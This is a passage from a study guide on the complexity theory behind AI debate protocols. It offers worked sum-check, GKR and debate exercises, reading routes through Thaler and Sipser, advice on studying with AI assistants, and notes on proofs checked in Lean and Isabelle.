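An exercise for stage 2 is to work out Bob's chance of challenging a false answer when five studies all say yes and the conclusion follows the majority. Changing any three answers flips the conclusion, so giving each answer a weight of 1/3 puts a total weight of 1 on every group of three. The fractional block sensitivity is therefore 5/3. Bob challenges each answer with probability 1/5, and if the conclusion is false, at least three answers are false, so he picks a false one at least 3/5 of the time. For the query complexity paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a quick check is to calculate how many bits the judge reads in the gate-checking protocol for a circuit with 2³⁰ gates (the answer is 33).

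The test for stage 3 is to find where the factor 2^q enters the bound on Bob's computation. It comes from storing one probability for each combination of true and false subclaims, which makes 1,024 probabilities for ten subclaims. The proof stores them this way to use online gradient descent. An open problem in the UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda is to remove one of the factors in this bound or prove it necessary. A reader who can say where each factor comes from is ready to work on that problem.

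#### Working on single-prover protocols

People who want to improve the protocols of Chen and colleagues or Guan and colleagues can go straight from the first route to this one, which takes about 120 more hours.

| Stage | Read | Practise | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sum-check | Thaler 2.1, 3.1–3.5 and 4.1 | Thaler's exercises in 3.6; write a sum-check program | 25 |
| 2. Circuits | Sipser 9.3; Thaler 4.5.2 and 4.6 | work through a small circuit by hand | 20 |
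| 3. Long proofs, few queries | Thaler 7.3, 7.4, 9.1, 9.2 and 10.1 | build a hash tree and check one entry | 25 |
| 4. Oracles and papers | Section 1.3.1 of Aaronson and Wigderson; both 2026 papers | mark every query to the oracle | 50 |

Start by running sum-check on paper. Take the formula "x and (y or z)", which three assignments satisfy. As a polynomial it is x(y + z − yz). Work modulo 101 with the challenges 4, 6 and 2. The honest messages should be

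3X, then 4Y + 4, then 24 − 20Z,

and the last claim should be −16, which is 85. The verifier's own calculation gives 4 × (6 + 2 − 12) = −16, so she accepts.

The reader can next play a dishonest prover who claims five assignments. The simplest lie adds the error times X to the honest message. Here the error is 2, so the first message changes from 3X to 5X, which passes the verifier's check because 0 + 5 = 5. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0, so if the challenge is 4, the prover has to defend 20 when the true value is 12.

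The same lie can be used to test a program. A prover who repeats it in every round, and goes back to honest messages if a challenge happens to be 0, should succeed about 294 times in 10,000 runs. Fewer than 240 successes or more than 350 almost certainly means the program has a bug. Removing the verifier's check on the degree of the messages should then let the prover convince the verifier of almost any false count, using the trick with Fermat's little theorem.

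One more change to the program shows why sum-check fails for human judgement. The reader can replace "y or z" with a function that accepts only 0 and 1 and reports an error for anything else, and have the prover compute his messages from a full table of the function's answers. The program will then complete all three rounds but stop at the verifier's last calculation, which needs the function's value at (6, 2).

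Students can check such a program against free Rust code that implements sum-check from Thaler's Section 4.1, the matrix-multiplication check from Section 2.2 and several later protocols. The code follows the book's presentation closely and can use small fields, so a reader can follow the output by hand. It is for education only, and nobody has audited its security. Students will learn more by writing their own version before reading this one.

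For stage 2, readers can check their progress by reworking the earlier GKR example, with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, after changing the output gate from multiplication to addition. The output becomes 15, and the prover's first message becomes (1 − B)(15 + 9B), which equals 15 at B = 0 and 0 at B = 1.

You can test your understanding of stage 3 by explaining what goes wrong in Kilian's argument if the prover learns which places the verifier will read before sending the root of the hash tree. The prover could then write a string that is correct in those places and meaningless everywhere else.

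Readers can check their progress in stage 4 with two exercises. The first is to mark each step that queries the oracle in Chen and colleagues' simplest protocol. The cryptographic proof in the middle should have no marks. The second is to calculate how many random checks give a 99% chance of exposing a false output when the computation is 5%-robust. The answer is 90, because 0.95⁹⁰ is just below 0.01.

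### Common wrong turns

Sipser's book begins with more than 100 pages on automata and context-free grammars. Many people read textbooks from the first page, but no debate paper depends on this material. Leike's selection requires more reading than the first route and still doesn't prepare a student to follow the 2018 theorem. Many undergraduate courses end at NP-completeness, so it is easy to make the mistake of stopping there.

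Most of the second half of Thaler's book is for engineers, so it is easy to read more of it than debate research requires. Readers interested only in debate can leave the whole book until they need it.

Other people begin with the newest or most prominent paper. If they start with the prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they will meet several unfamiliar subjects at once, and when they get stuck, they will find it hard to tell which subject is the problem.

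### Studying with AI assistants

AI assistants can explain a definition in several ways, criticise an attempted proof and invent new exercises. This is especially useful for complexity theory, because few courses publish solutions. But a student who lets an assistant do the exercises may learn very little.

There is still little evidence on learning with AI. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, found 52 papers that could test cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but that neither use helped consistently.

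The March 2026 edition of the Stanford review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues) suggests why people may overrate AI help. Students did better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had access to AI, but results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. Tutoring tools that gave step-by-step reasoning instead of direct answers were more promising than general-purpose ones.

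Some syntheses of this research report much larger benefits, but *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) reports that a separate review found them fatally flawed. The Stanford reviews concern schools, and although many participants in the research were adults, some experiments lasted a single 20-minute session. The research is therefore weak evidence about an adult who works through Sipser alone for several months.

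It does support one precaution, testing yourself without the assistant. This means attempting each exercise first, then asking for a hint or the first wrong step in your attempt rather than a solution, and solving the exercise again a day or two later with the assistant closed. The readiness tests above are of little use if an assistant answers them.

An assistant can also act as a dishonest prover. You can ask it to defend a false count in sum-check while you choose the challenges and check the arithmetic, or to hide one error in a correct proof for you to find. Known misprints are also good practice. For example, you can try to find the mistake in the linearisation formula in Beame's notes by comparing it with the definition before asking the assistant to explain it.

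### Machine-checked proofs

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The most relevant here are Lean and Isabelle. Learning to write proofs in either takes weeks, which is too long for someone on the first route, but reading the definitions and theorems takes much less time.

*Complexitylib*, a Lean library whose model of a computer follows Arora and Barak, suits this kind of reading. Its developers keep definitions and theorem statements in separate files from the proofs, so a reader can check what a theorem means and rely on Lean to check the proof. The library covers the NP-completeness of satisfiability, the PCP theorem and the easy direction of IP = PSPACE, but its list of main results doesn't include the hard direction. The developers use AI to write proofs, but they don't accept any mathematical claim just because an AI system makes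 it.

#### Sum-check

Garvía Bosshard and colleagues checked the soundness of sum-check in Isabelle, and their code is in the Archive of Formal Proofs under *Sumcheck Protocol*. As far as they knew, this was the first machine-checked security analysis of a proof system whose number of rounds grows with the input.

Their work shows how informal proofs can skip over details. The usual proof is by induction. After each challenge, the prover and verifier are left with a polynomial in one fewer variable, and the proof applies the theorem to that polynomial. But the challenge may change the polynomial more than expected. In the earlier example

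p(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃),

setting x₁ = 1 leaves 1 − x₃. This polynomial has lost x₂ as well as x₁, and its total degree has fallen from 3 to 1. A theorem about polynomials with exactly two variables and degree exactly 3 would not apply to it. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues had to state their theorem more generally for the induction to work. Trying to write the induction in full, and checking whether it covers this case, is a good exercise even without a proof checker.

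They also separated the protocol from the algebra by giving a general proof that uses only a short list of properties of polynomials, never their formula. The most important property is the limit on how often two different polynomials can agree. Students who are unsure why sum-check is sound can look for where the proof uses it.

Students on the third route can also run the prover and verifier in *sumcheck-lean4* and compare their messages with those of their own program. *ArkLib*, a larger Lean library, includes sum-check and protocols used in practice. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) explains that ArkLib treats a complicated proof system as a chain of simple interactive steps, each of which reduces one claim to another. Thaler's chapters on the same protocols are an easier starting point.

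#### Debate

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* proves the main theorem of doubly-efficient debate in Lean. To see what the theorem claims, a reader needs only the three files that define computations with an oracle, give the protocol and state the final result. Irving called it "a fairly simple theorem" and wrote the proof partly to learn the differences between two versions of Lean.

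Comparing the Lean theorem with the published one is a useful test for the second route, because they differ. The Lean version counts only oracle queries and leaves out memory. The published theorem requires the computation to be stable near every oracle, while the Lean version requires this only near the oracle that the debate uses. This weaker sensitivity condition covers more cases, so the Lean result is slightly stronger in this respect.

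#### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes its stated theorem, but the theorem may not be the one a reader has in mind. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (Kim, 2026) includes a theorem that Isabelle can check about a polynomial that matches the verifier's polynomial at 0 and 1 but differs from it elsewhere. For example, x and x² are equal at 0 and 1 but not at 5. The verifier evaluates her polynomial at a random point, so the theorem doesn't limit her chance of accepting a false claim. Kim fills this gap with an ordinary written proof.

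AI systems drafted Kim's paper, including the written proofs, and wrote the formal code under Kim's direction. The paper lists which results Isabelle has checked and which have only written proofs. Readers of AI-assisted work should look for such a list. They still need to understand the definitions well enough to notice when a theorem is about the wrong object.

### Explaining a theorem aloud

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, has a similar problem with its authors. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work.

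Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, authors record a 20- to 30-minute talk on the problem, the main results, the proof ideas and the main difficulties. They may use AI to prepare slides, but one of them must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

The same format makes a good final test for any of the three routes. For the 2018 theorem, a student would explain what a debate is, state the theorem, show why the formula game decides TQBF, and explain how to turn a long computation into a short formula. Twenty minutes without notes is enough, and the parts the student rushes or leaves vague are the ones to study again.

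Recording a talk doesn't test whether the speaker can answer questions, though, and the STOC committee worries about speakers who cannot answer basic ones. Giving the talk to a listener who interrupts is a harder test. Good questions for a talk on debate include what happens if the honest debater misses a flaw, which step would fail if the judge made mistakes, and whether the proof still works when part of the formula is a person's opinion.
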